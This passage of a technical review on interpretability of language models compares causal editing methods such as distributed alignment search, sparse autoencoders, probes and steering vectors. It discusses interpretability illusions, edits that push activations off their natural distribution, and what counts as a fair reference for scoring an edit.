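In every column, the mask over sparse autoencoder features does worse than the mask over plain neurons. Poor reconstruction can't easily explain this, because Mueller and colleagues added the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the base activation back into the edited state. The masks were also trained on the expected outputs, which gave them more help in finding the right features than a researcher would normally have. The weaker result for autoencoder features fits the earlier results on two-name sentences,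 where autoencoders trained on general web text gave poor edits.

### When the pairs fail to separate two variables

In the addition task, a badly chosen pair can easily produce a false match. MIB includes pairs such as 17 + 75 (the base) and 11 + 71 (the source), which have the same tens digits but differ in the carry. The base answer is 92. Without the carry it would be 82, which is also the source answer. An edit that transfers the whole source answer therefore gets a perfect score on this pair, even if the network has no separate representation of the carry.

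On pairs of this kind, the full vector and DAS both seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers. Mueller and colleagues think both methods had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead. On random pairs, where the carry does not determine the answer, the apparent success disappeared. The 65% in the table averages over both kinds of pair and is weak evidence for a carry variable.

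If every method scores low, the hypothesis may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues consider it possible that these models have no carry variable, or that they store it in a form that linear directions cannot capture. The expected outputs are derived from the hypothesised algorithm, so if the network adds numbers in another way, even a perfect description of its internal states would not score 100%.

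### A learned subspace as the reference

Mueller and colleagues call DAS a "skyline" for methods that find features without supervision. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) had already used it this way in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tried to change which country GPT-2 Small assigned to a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. They compared four public sparse autoencoders against individual neurons as the lower reference and DAS as the upper one. These are the scores at layer 1 when the country was the target.

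| Features | Country changes | Continent stays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Apollo autoencoder, two training losses | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo autoencoder, one training loss | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom autoencoder | 49% | 36% | 43% |

Every method except the Bloom autoencoder changed the country well, so most of the gap between DAS and the other methods comes from how well they leave the continent unchanged. The mask over neurons selected 89% of them, which is close to a full-state swap and has the same weakness. At layer 5, the OpenAI autoencoder scored 70%, slightly below the neurons' 73%, and the others were further behind.

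Some of the autoencoders also reduced the model's accuracy before anyone edited a feature. Replacing the layer 1 activation with the Bloom autoencoder's reconstruction reduced accuracy on the countries and continents to about half. Chaudhary and Geiger report that one Apollo autoencoder reduced it to almost zero, which is hard to reconcile with that autoencoder's 86% success in changing the country. These are early autoencoders, and the results are little evidence of what better training could achieve, but they are a good reason to report a reconstruction check alongside an editing score.

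The 94% DAS score shows that separate linear subspaces are enough for the task, so an autoencoder whose features spanned those subspaces could match it. The score doesn't rule out a better result from another method. It may also overstate what GPT-2 has learned about cities in general, because the study used only 40 cities and split the pairs at random, so the same cities appeared in training and testing. In RAVEL's test on unseen cities, which had more attributes to separate, even multi-task DAS reached only 73.4%.

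MIB's results already suggested that DAS is not an upper bound. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the neuron mask scored 43% on the carry and DAS scored 35%. A public competition later produced a larger improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the only team that entered its causal-variable section. One of the team's methods added a nonlinear function (tanh) to DAS, and the other added both tanh and a small neural network.

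On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler method raised the best-layer score from 83% to 89% for the continent, from 64% to 79% for the country and from 70% to 79% for the language. The score for the carry stayed at 65%. The version with the extra network did about as well on cities and raised the score for the multiple-choice position from 91% to 94%. A sparse autoencoder that matched DAS on the country would therefore still have been 15 points below an achievable score.

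These gains could mean that DAS had missed a better subspace, if the final edit is an ordinary subspace swap. According to Arad and colleagues, the team used the small network only during training. But they also warn that a flexible map can learn the variable from the training examples even if the model does not represent it, and they ask for further controls before the higher scores are treated as discoveries about the model. The two methods scored nearly the same on cities, which suggests that the extra flexibility was not the main source of the gain there.

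### Classifiers that estimate what an edit changed

RAVEL and MIB use the model's answers as evidence of what an edit changed. In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) instead examined the edited activation with what they call oracle probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from an activation. These probes estimate what the edit did but don't supply a replacement activation known to be correct, so they are not oracle baselines.

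Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the girl with the keys … the door", where the model has to fill in "locks" or "lock". The target property is whether the subject (girl) is singular or plural, and the edit should leave the number of the noun just before the gap (keys) unchanged. They edited the activation at the gap after the last layer, immediately before BERT makes its prediction. The prediction depends only on this activation, and there are no later layers that could restore the original information from other words.

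Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target:

completeness = 1 − TV(probabilities after the edit, intended probabilities)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the edit should make the subject plural, the intended probability of "plural" is 1. Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the other property:

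selectivity = 1 − TV(probabilities after the edit, probabilities before it) / m

Here m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. If the probe gives the subject an 80% chance of being plural after the edit, completeness is 0.8. If its probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.67.

Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity in a reliability score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 0.73 in this example. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0. With RAVEL's ordinary average, its score would be about 0.5. A full-state swap from an arbitrary sentence with a plural subject would be almost perfectly complete, but its selectivity would depend on whether the other nouns happened to match.

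They tested six ways of editing an activation without a counterfactual run. AlterRep moves the activation across the decision boundaries of a set of linear classifiers. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow a classifier's gradient until the classifier predicts the other value. INLP and RLACE only delete information, so their intended result is a 50% chance of each value. Every method has an adjustable edit strength, and the table uses the strength with the highest reliability.

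| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete, but beyond a certain strength they became less selective, and reliability levelled off or fell. No method scored well on both completeness and selectivity at every strength. The deletion methods changed little about the other noun, but they also left much of the information about the subject in place. Canby and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is inherent. Their results support that for these methods, but they tested only six methods on two properties of one model, so they can't rule out an edit that avoids it.

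The probes are imperfect, identifying the subject's number correctly in 99.4% of cases and the other noun's number in 88.4%. To keep them from confusing the two properties, Canby and colleagues trained them on sentences in which neither predicted the other, and on different data from the classifiers that guided the edits. But an edit designed to change one classifier's prediction may also change another's without producing the state that BERT would compute for a real plural subject. The researchers therefore also fed the edited activations to BERT's prediction layer, and found that the more complete and reliable edits had larger and more consistent effects on its choice of verb.

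*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It introduces an editing method, HDMI, which reaches perfect completeness and has higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on all but one group of tests. In that group, which tests reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", FGSM is more selective. AlterRep also reached perfect completeness on BERT while disturbing the other noun, so the selectivity scores are more informative for comparing these methods.

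## A subspace edit that does more than replacing the whole component

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that swapping part of a state can have an effect even when swapping the full state has none. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda found a single direction in one layer of GPT-2 Small whose swap removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, whereas swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference.

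DAS can legitimately beat a full-vector swap when the swap also copies information that should stay the same. That explanation doesn't apply here, because the two prompts differ only in the property under test.

### The effect in two dimensions

Suppose a site holds two numbers. The state is h = (−1, 0) in the base run and h′ = (1, 0) in the counterfactual run, and later layers read only the second number. Replacing h with h′ leaves the second number at 0, so the output does not change.

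Now swap only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its projection onto v is (1, 1). The edited state is therefore

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. Swapping only the complement, the direction (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and moves the output the other way. The full swap leaves the output unchanged because it makes both changes and they cancel.

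The first coordinate tracks the concept, but nothing later in the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Later layers do use the second coordinate, but it has the same value in both runs, so they call it dormant. Swapping along either axis alone has no effect. Swapping along the diagonal changes both coordinates, so the difference in the disconnected coordinate moves the dormant one to a value it doesn't normally take.

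For a direction at angle α to the first axis, the swap changes the second coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, or sin 2α. The change is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 1, and falls to 0.34 at 10 degrees. A search that rewards large effects should therefore favour roughly equal mixtures, provided the dormant coordinate is constant.

In a real network the concept also reaches the output by some other path. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons. With the signs arranged as in a later reply to their paper, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is

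y = 2h₂ + h₃

Suppose the component under study is the first two neurons, and x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the counterfactual run. A full swap of the component gives (5, 0), and the output stays at 1. A diagonal swap gives (3, 2), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the counterfactual answer, so the diagonal swap would get a perfect score even though h₃, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1.

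A larger subspace does not prevent this effect. The appendix to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* points out that one can add to the diagonal any number of directions that hardly vary between the prompts. The swap leaves those directions almost unchanged, so the effect remains.

### Name position in GPT-2 Small

The main experiment again uses indirect object identification, with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to the name mover heads in later layers. The counterfactual prompt has the same names in the opposite order. Copying only its position signal to the last token should make the name movers attend to the wrong name and the model answer "John".

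Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal in the feed-forward network of layer 8. This network sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but earlier work had not found that it takes part in the task. Its output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state are therefore disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later.

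The table shows how far each swap reduced the margin between "Mary" and "John". At 100% the margin is gone, and above 100% the model scores "John" higher on average. The last column gives the share of prompts in which the order reversed. The readable part of a direction is the part the next step can use. That next step is the output matrix for the feed-forward network and the name movers' query matrices for the residual stream.

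| Swapped part, last token of layer 8 | Margin reduced by | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state of the feed-forward network | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that state | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

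If the full hidden state is the oracle, the learned direction's recovered fraction is 46.7 divided by −8, or about −584%, which is meaningless. If the full residual stream is the oracle, the fraction is 38%, which could be mistaken for a sizeable contribution from one component.

The third row shows the mechanism. The output matrix discards the unreadable part of the direction, so swapping that part alone has no effect. Yet removing it from the direction cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, as the two-dimensional example predicts. Makelov and colleagues also measured what the network writes to the residual stream in the direction the name movers use. This output hardly depended on the order of the names before the swap but depended on it strongly afterward.

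They then repeated the search on a feed-forward network with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real network's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The random network had learned nothing about names, so the effect of such a direction depends mainly on where the layer sits in the model.

The learned direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Removing its unreadable part made little difference, and only the heads already known to carry the position signal wrote to it differently for the two orders. A direction computed from the name movers' attention, without training on the model's answers, reduced the margin by 111.5%. Replacing the learned direction still reduced the margin more than replacing the full residual stream, by 140.7% compared with 123.6%. DAS trained the direction to move this margin as far as possible, so some overshoot is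 unsurprising, and I would not take the extra 17 points as evidence of more information about position.

### Facts in GPT-2 XL

A second experiment used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a direction in a feed-forward network that, when swapped, would replace one answer with the other, and they repeated this across the model's layers. Swapping the learned directions often changed the answer, but swapping the full hidden state had a negligible effect. Removing the directions' unreadable parts eliminated their effect.

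These swaps are closely related to a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights. Let u be the hidden activation for the Eiffel Tower, W the output matrix, and c the amount of v that the swap adds. The swap changes the layer's output by cWv. A permanent edit to the weights can do the same:

W′ = W + abᵀ, with a = cWv and bᵀu = 1

Multiplying W′ by u gives Wu + cWv, the same output as the swap. The added matrix abᵀ has rank one, like the edits that the fact-editing method ROME makes. Unlike the swap, the new weights apply at every token, but both changed the model's predictions in almost the same way.

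The equivalence offers an explanation for the puzzling earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. For the edit to work, the layer only needs one direction that identifies the subject and another that can push the output towards the new answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues expect such cases to be common. One part of a model often passes a signal to another through the residual stream, past layers that play no role in the exchange. A feed-forward network in between can usually still detect the signal in its input, which supplies the disconnected direction. Its output matrix can usually write the same signal, which supplies the dormant one. This argument is based on typical architecture and does not measure how often researchers are misled.

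They recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream, where a signal at that token cannot bypass the edit, and testing more than the final output. As in their experiments, researchers can compare a direction with a full swap of the component, remove the direction's unreadable part, check which earlier components write to it, and see whether it behaves as expected on ordinary text.

### Is it an illusion?

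Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion because the edit appears to find a variable that it actually creates. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects that label. It describes the results as ordinary facts about distributed representations, in which information is spread over combinations of neurons. Geiger is an author of both papers.

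Their main argument uses the three-neuron network. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the diagonal becomes a hidden unit of its own, and the output is the sum of three contributions:

y = x − x + x

The diagonal supplies the first x, its complement supplies −x, and h₃ supplies the last x. Swapping only the diagonal gives x′ − x + x = x′. In this description, the input has two positive routes to the output, and the swap uses one of them. We cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the original axes or the rotated ones are the right description.

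Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for unreadable parts can reject a good direction. They treat all three neurons as one component, and the obvious faithful direction is (0, 0, 1), which is h₃. The output reads the hidden state along (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, they calculate that swapping along this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

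However, that figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. A proper subspace swap needs a unit vector, and rescaling the readable part to length 1 moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the direction look more illusory, but a direct calculation gives the opposite result. Their broader point survives because the supposedly illusory diagonal also passes the rescaled test. The output here is a single number, so every direction has the same readable part after rescaling and gets the same test result. The test does work when the component contains only the first two neurons, so its result depends on what researchers count as a component.

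The reply is more persuasive about the size of the effects. The direction in the feed-forward network reversed only 4.2% of preferences, while the model answers about 92% of the prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to find the variable. They reran the experiment and got 4% for the feed-forward network and 70% for the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the data. They also object to the margin measure because the margin can halve while the model's behaviour barely changes, as happens when the probability of one of two answers falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

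That objection is weaker in this experiment, where the average margin was about 3.3. Reducing that margin by 46.7% lowers the odds of "Mary" over "John" from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so an edit to one component could matter without reversing many answers.

On factual recall, Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The direction need only produce "Rome" whenever the source prompt is about the Colosseum, so its success does not show how the model stores locations in general. Makelov and colleagues themselves suspect that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The objection does not apply to the name experiment, whose test set used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

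The original paper shows that a swap can change the output through a component that does not normally carry the information, and that this happens in a real model. It does not show that a well-trained DAS direction with high accuracy on new examples is likely to be false. The reply shows that the unreadable-part test is not a general definition of a false result. But I don't think its argument about latent causal structure justifies treating the layer 8 direction as an explanation of GPT-2, because random weights worked even better.

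### States the network does not normally produce

The diagonal swap ends at (0, 1), a state found in neither run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts ask when such departures from the natural distribution matter. They prove that coordinate swaps produce these departures and measure them in three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, reconstructing activations with an SAE, and using a version of DAS that also learns the subspace's size. All three produce states further from the natural ones than natural variation would explain.

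A departure is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. If a matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the next layer receives the same input. The same can happen with nonlinear layers. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 1 to 3 has no effect, even if 3 never normally occurs together with the other coordinates' values. But a change that cancels out in Wh may still alter the individual products of weights and activations, which would matter to someone studying those products.

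Other departures activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four input coordinates and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either class B state changes the decision to A. For the second state, the change comes from u₁, which also fires for one of the natural class A states. For the first state, it comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for all four natural states, so the edit produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

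Moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states removes this effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the departure caused it. But both edited states move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where every unit is zero, so the correction also undoes the edit that worked through u₁. An average of natural states does not always affect the network as a natural state would, so an edit that fails after this correction did not necessarily rely on a hidden pathway.

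An edit can also cross a dormant boundary, so that it looks correct in the tested contexts but changes the answer in others. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a class C, whose score is u₃ plus a context value minus 1. After the edit that activates u₃, the network chooses C when the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas with the natural states the value has to exceed 1.25. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not detect this change.

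### Keeping edited states close to natural ones

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues added a second term to the DAS loss. Suppose a swap should give a state with the value "plural" for one variable and "past tense" for another. They average natural activations that have both values and penalise the edited state for its distance from this average:

loss = DAS loss + ε · (distance from the average natural state)

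The distance term combines squared Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, and ε sets its weight. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the edited states closer to the natural distribution without lowering DAS accuracy.

A modified version penalises only departures in the directions that represent the variables. On a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues compared training with this penalty alone and training with the usual DAS loss. Both gave accuracy above 99%. The earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other, was 0.007 with the penalty and 0.032 with DAS. When they trained on one group of classes and tested on another, the penalty gave better accuracy, and smaller departures in training predicted better results.

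The evidence for better generalisation comes only from this small synthetic task. The method needs labels for the variables, and its target can have the problem described above, since the average of two class A states in the toy network is not in class A. Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways. They advise researchers to report any departures that later layers might use and to test edits in several contexts.

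*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of failures in merged language models, follows this advice. Its edits moved the state by 1.5–3.6% of its length in an early layer and by 5.3–14.3% in a late one. Even the largest shift was at most 0.6 times the natural spread between prompts. The paper reports these distances as well as behaviour because unchanged behaviour alone could not rule out dormant effects.

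The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is meant to automate this judgement. It measures how far an edited activation lies from natural ones, scaled by their natural variation, and flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged edit pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. But the size of an effect doesn't show whether it came from the model's usual mechanism. The default threshold of 2 also looks too low. If 768-dimensional activations were normally distributed, a typical one would lie about 28 units from the centre on this scale, so the library would flag almost every natural activation.

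### Tests with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits rely on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but can activate when an edit produces an unusual state. Switching them off shows whether a successful edit needed them.

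They then trained DAS in the modified models on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" for a noun such as "king", and making a verb agree with its subject. The table gives the share of successful edits in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin. The ranges cover three kinds of pathway that drive individual neurons outside the values they naturally take.

| Model | Gender of pronoun | Verb agreement |
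|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS therefore often uses a hidden pathway when one is available and easy to activate. The lower figures for verb agreement fit Liu and Chen's suggestion that a shortcut helps less when the natural signal is strong. But Liu and Chen designed the pathways to be effective, so these figures do not show how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

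Distance from the natural states did not identify the false successes. On the gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting them, where 0.5 is chance, so edits that relied on planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine edits did. This counts against any remedy that only keeps the edited site close to its natural distribution.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They restricted each neuron there to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's margin disappeared. For pathways that drive neurons out of range, this separated false successes from genuine ones with scores of 0.82 to 1.00. A fourth kind of pathway creates an unnatural combination of values while keeping every neuron in range, and for it scores fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

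They also added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2 on the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty reduced false successes, lowering the success rate from 66% to 17% for one kind of out-of-range pathway and by smaller amounts for the other two, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

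In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods, including DAS, relied heavily on out-of-range activity. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often the problem arises, but the check misses many false successes. In the modified models, it detected 80–94% of those that worked through out-of-range pathways but at most 2.6% of those that worked through in-range ones. It also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it could easily miss the direction that Makelov and colleagues found, which works through the attention of the name mover heads.

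One group of edits in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B did look suspicious. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the main direction of variation and the direction it had originally found, it succeeded on 154 verb agreement prompts, about 6% of the total. Of these successes, 49 depended heavily on out-of-range activity. Under the same restriction in Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes depended heavily on such activity. Without a planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen can't confirm that the Qwen edits used the wrong mechanism, and they present them only as candidates for closer inspection.

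## Steering that works where the model's own activation does not

Distributed alignment search takes its new values from a second run of the model, whereas in steering, researchers add a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to an activation at whatever strength works best. When the vector changes the answer, one natural explanation is that it puts the model into the state that a different prompt would have produced. If so, inserting that real state at the same place should also change the answer.

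In 2026, researchers tested this prediction on two language models, and it failed in both. They also built a case in which a model does continue its calculation from an edited value.

### An edited value that the model goes on to use

The contrasting case is a multiplication task with eight states, the quaternions 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. Each move multiplies the current state, so multiplying k by i gives j. The letter depends only on how often each move has occurred, but the sign also depends on the order, since i times j is k but j times i is −k. A model therefore has to keep track of the order. The researchers gave the states and moves arbitrary one-token names. They repeated the experiment with the eight symmetries of a square as the states.

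One fine-tuned copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to write out the state after every move before giving the final answer. A second copy, trained on the same sequences, learned to give only the final answer.

At layer 12 of 28, the researchers edited the 3,584-dimensional activation at the token for the current sign, replacing its components along 16 directions with values for the opposite sign. The text still contained k, but the activation now stood for −k. If the next move was i, a model that used the edited value should write −j.

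The next sign fitted the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the symmetries, compared with about 2% for edits to random directions. The random edits scored far below the 50% expected by chance because changing the sign of one state always changes the sign of the next, so a model unaffected by the edit gives the opposite sign every time. Replacing the whole activation was no more effective than replacing the part in 16 directions, so the smaller edit matched its oracle at this site. One direction was enough for the quaternions and two for the symmetries.

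The original model and the copy trained on final answers stayed at chance on this test. A simple classifier could read the sign from the edited token perfectly in all three models, as expected, since the token is the sign. Only the model trained to write out its states had learned to update the sign correctly. The researchers repeated the training on Mistral-7B with similar results. The version trained to write out its states scored 93% and 94%, compared with 44–54% for the other two.

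### Supplying a state or supplying an answer

These scores could still be misleading. If the replacement contains the answer to the next step, the model only has to copy it.

The researchers therefore kept the edit the same and changed the next move. From −k, the move i leads to −j, but the move j leads to i. An edit that only made the model write a minus sign would give the correct sign for i and the wrong one for j. The result matched the supplied move more often than a different one, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the symmetries. An edit with no effect would have produced a difference of 0.

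For the other control, they took the replacement activation from a source sequence that continued differently. Suppose the state in the source sequence was −k and the next move was j, so the next sign was plus. They inserted this activation into a sequence in which the next move was i, which should give a minus. If the edit had carried over the source's next sign, the model would have output a plus. The output matched the current move in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 90% for the symmetries, and matched the source's continuation in the rest.

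In these tests, the model received a correct written trace up to the edit. When it instead generated its own trace, the next sign fitted the edited state 90% of the time for the symmetries but 66% for the quaternions, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set in advance. They counted only traces that were correct up to the edit, which were 77% of the symmetry traces and 46% of the quaternion traces. Among these, the final answer followed from the edited state in 85% of symmetry cases and 72% of quaternion cases. These results cover only states that the model writes out as text, and a model that keeps its intermediate steps in hidden vectors might behave differently.

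### How a function vector is built

For the steering tests, the researchers used function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector is meant to represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, that a model has inferred from examples in its prompt.

To build one, researchers first run the model on many prompts with correct examples of the task. They average each attention head's output at the last token. They then run the model on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that the inputs and outputs no longer match. In each of these runs, they replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects:

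v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₙ

Here ā₁ is the average output of the first selected head, and so on. To steer the model, researchers add v to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

With ten heads from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% when the prompt's examples were shuffled, and from 5.5% to 57.5% when it had none. Todd and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that the model answered correctly with ten good examples.

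They also tried a simpler vector, the average of the whole residual stream at one layer over the correct prompts. Adding it gave 79.5% with shuffled examples and only 9.5% with none. The function vector, which combines outputs from selected heads, therefore worked better than an average of states the model had produced. But they added this average to an activation rather than replacing the activation with a real one, so this was not yet a comparison with an oracle.

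### The right activation at one layer

The 2026 experiment made that comparison using Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten examples with incorrectly paired inputs and outputs, followed by a question. Its counterfactual version paired the same inputs and outputs correctly. The researchers measured the log-probability margin between the right answer and an answer to another question of the same kind, such as "walked" and "jumped".

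The reference edit replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and again after every later layer. With this edit, both models gave the right answer a higher probability than the other answer on all 64 test prompts. The margin between the two answers rose by an average of 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the other by about 82 and 14, respectively.

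The table gives the average gain from each edit as a fraction of the reference gain. The "natural change" is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. The last four rows use vectors of the same length as the function vector.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
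| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change for the same prompt, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

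If the one-layer replacement were the oracle, the function vector's recovered fraction would be nearly 4,000% in Qwen and negative in Llama. These figures are meaningless because the denominators are close to zero. The reference that covers all the remaining layers gives a usable scale.

The function vector worked only when it was much larger than the natural change. The added vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, partly because the researchers had multiplied it by 15 and 10, values they chose on separate prompts. With a multiplier of 1, the default in *Steering off Course* (2025), it would still have been about 5 and 2.6 times as long. *Steering off Course* tested steering methods on 36 models and found that the best multiplier varied widely.

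These ratios do not mean that the edited states were 77 and 26 times further out than ordinary ones. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words and differ only in how the answers are paired with the questions, so their activations at an early layer could easily be similar, while two unrelated prompts might differ far more. Distance from natural states is also a poor guide to whether an edit uses the model's normal mechanism, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways.

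### What the reference can and cannot show

The researchers warn that their reference is not an upper bound, because an edit can produce a larger margin than the correct prompt does. The average for Llama's function vector was below 1, although its 95% confidence interval reached 1.084.

The reference is also weak evidence about where the model keeps the task information. It includes the activation at the last position after the last layer, which alone determines the model's prediction for the first token of the answer, so its success does not show that the last token already held the task information at the layer where the researchers added the function vector.

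### Other vectors of the same size

The two models responded differently to the equal-sized vectors. In Llama, only the function vector for the task clearly moved the margin towards the right answer. Scaling the natural change up to the same size moved the margin slightly the wrong way, so the function vector was not just an amplified version of that change.

In Qwen, the past-tense function vector worked no better than a function vector for another task or the lengthened natural change. A random direction had a smaller effect. The scoring may explain part of this, because both candidate answers were past-tense verbs. An edit could raise the score without supplying the idea of past tense, by making the model rely more on the verb in the question and less on the shuffled examples.

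Qwen scored 0.544 with the task's own vector and 0.665 with another task's vector, so it is hard to argue from the first score that the vector carries information about the task. Llama's result is more specific, but it still does not show that the vector recreated the state that a correct prompt would produce. The researchers also chose one setting per model because steering worked well there, and the settings differed in task, layer and strength, so the contrast is not evidence of a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

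Two further experiments examined what the vectors were doing. In the first, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a stable representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases tested, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama.

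In the second experiment, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. A vector that promoted whichever answer was correct should have favoured the other label after the swap. The part of the effect that followed the assignment was slightly negative, at −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, so the models could usually do the task.

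### The information may arrive at a later layer

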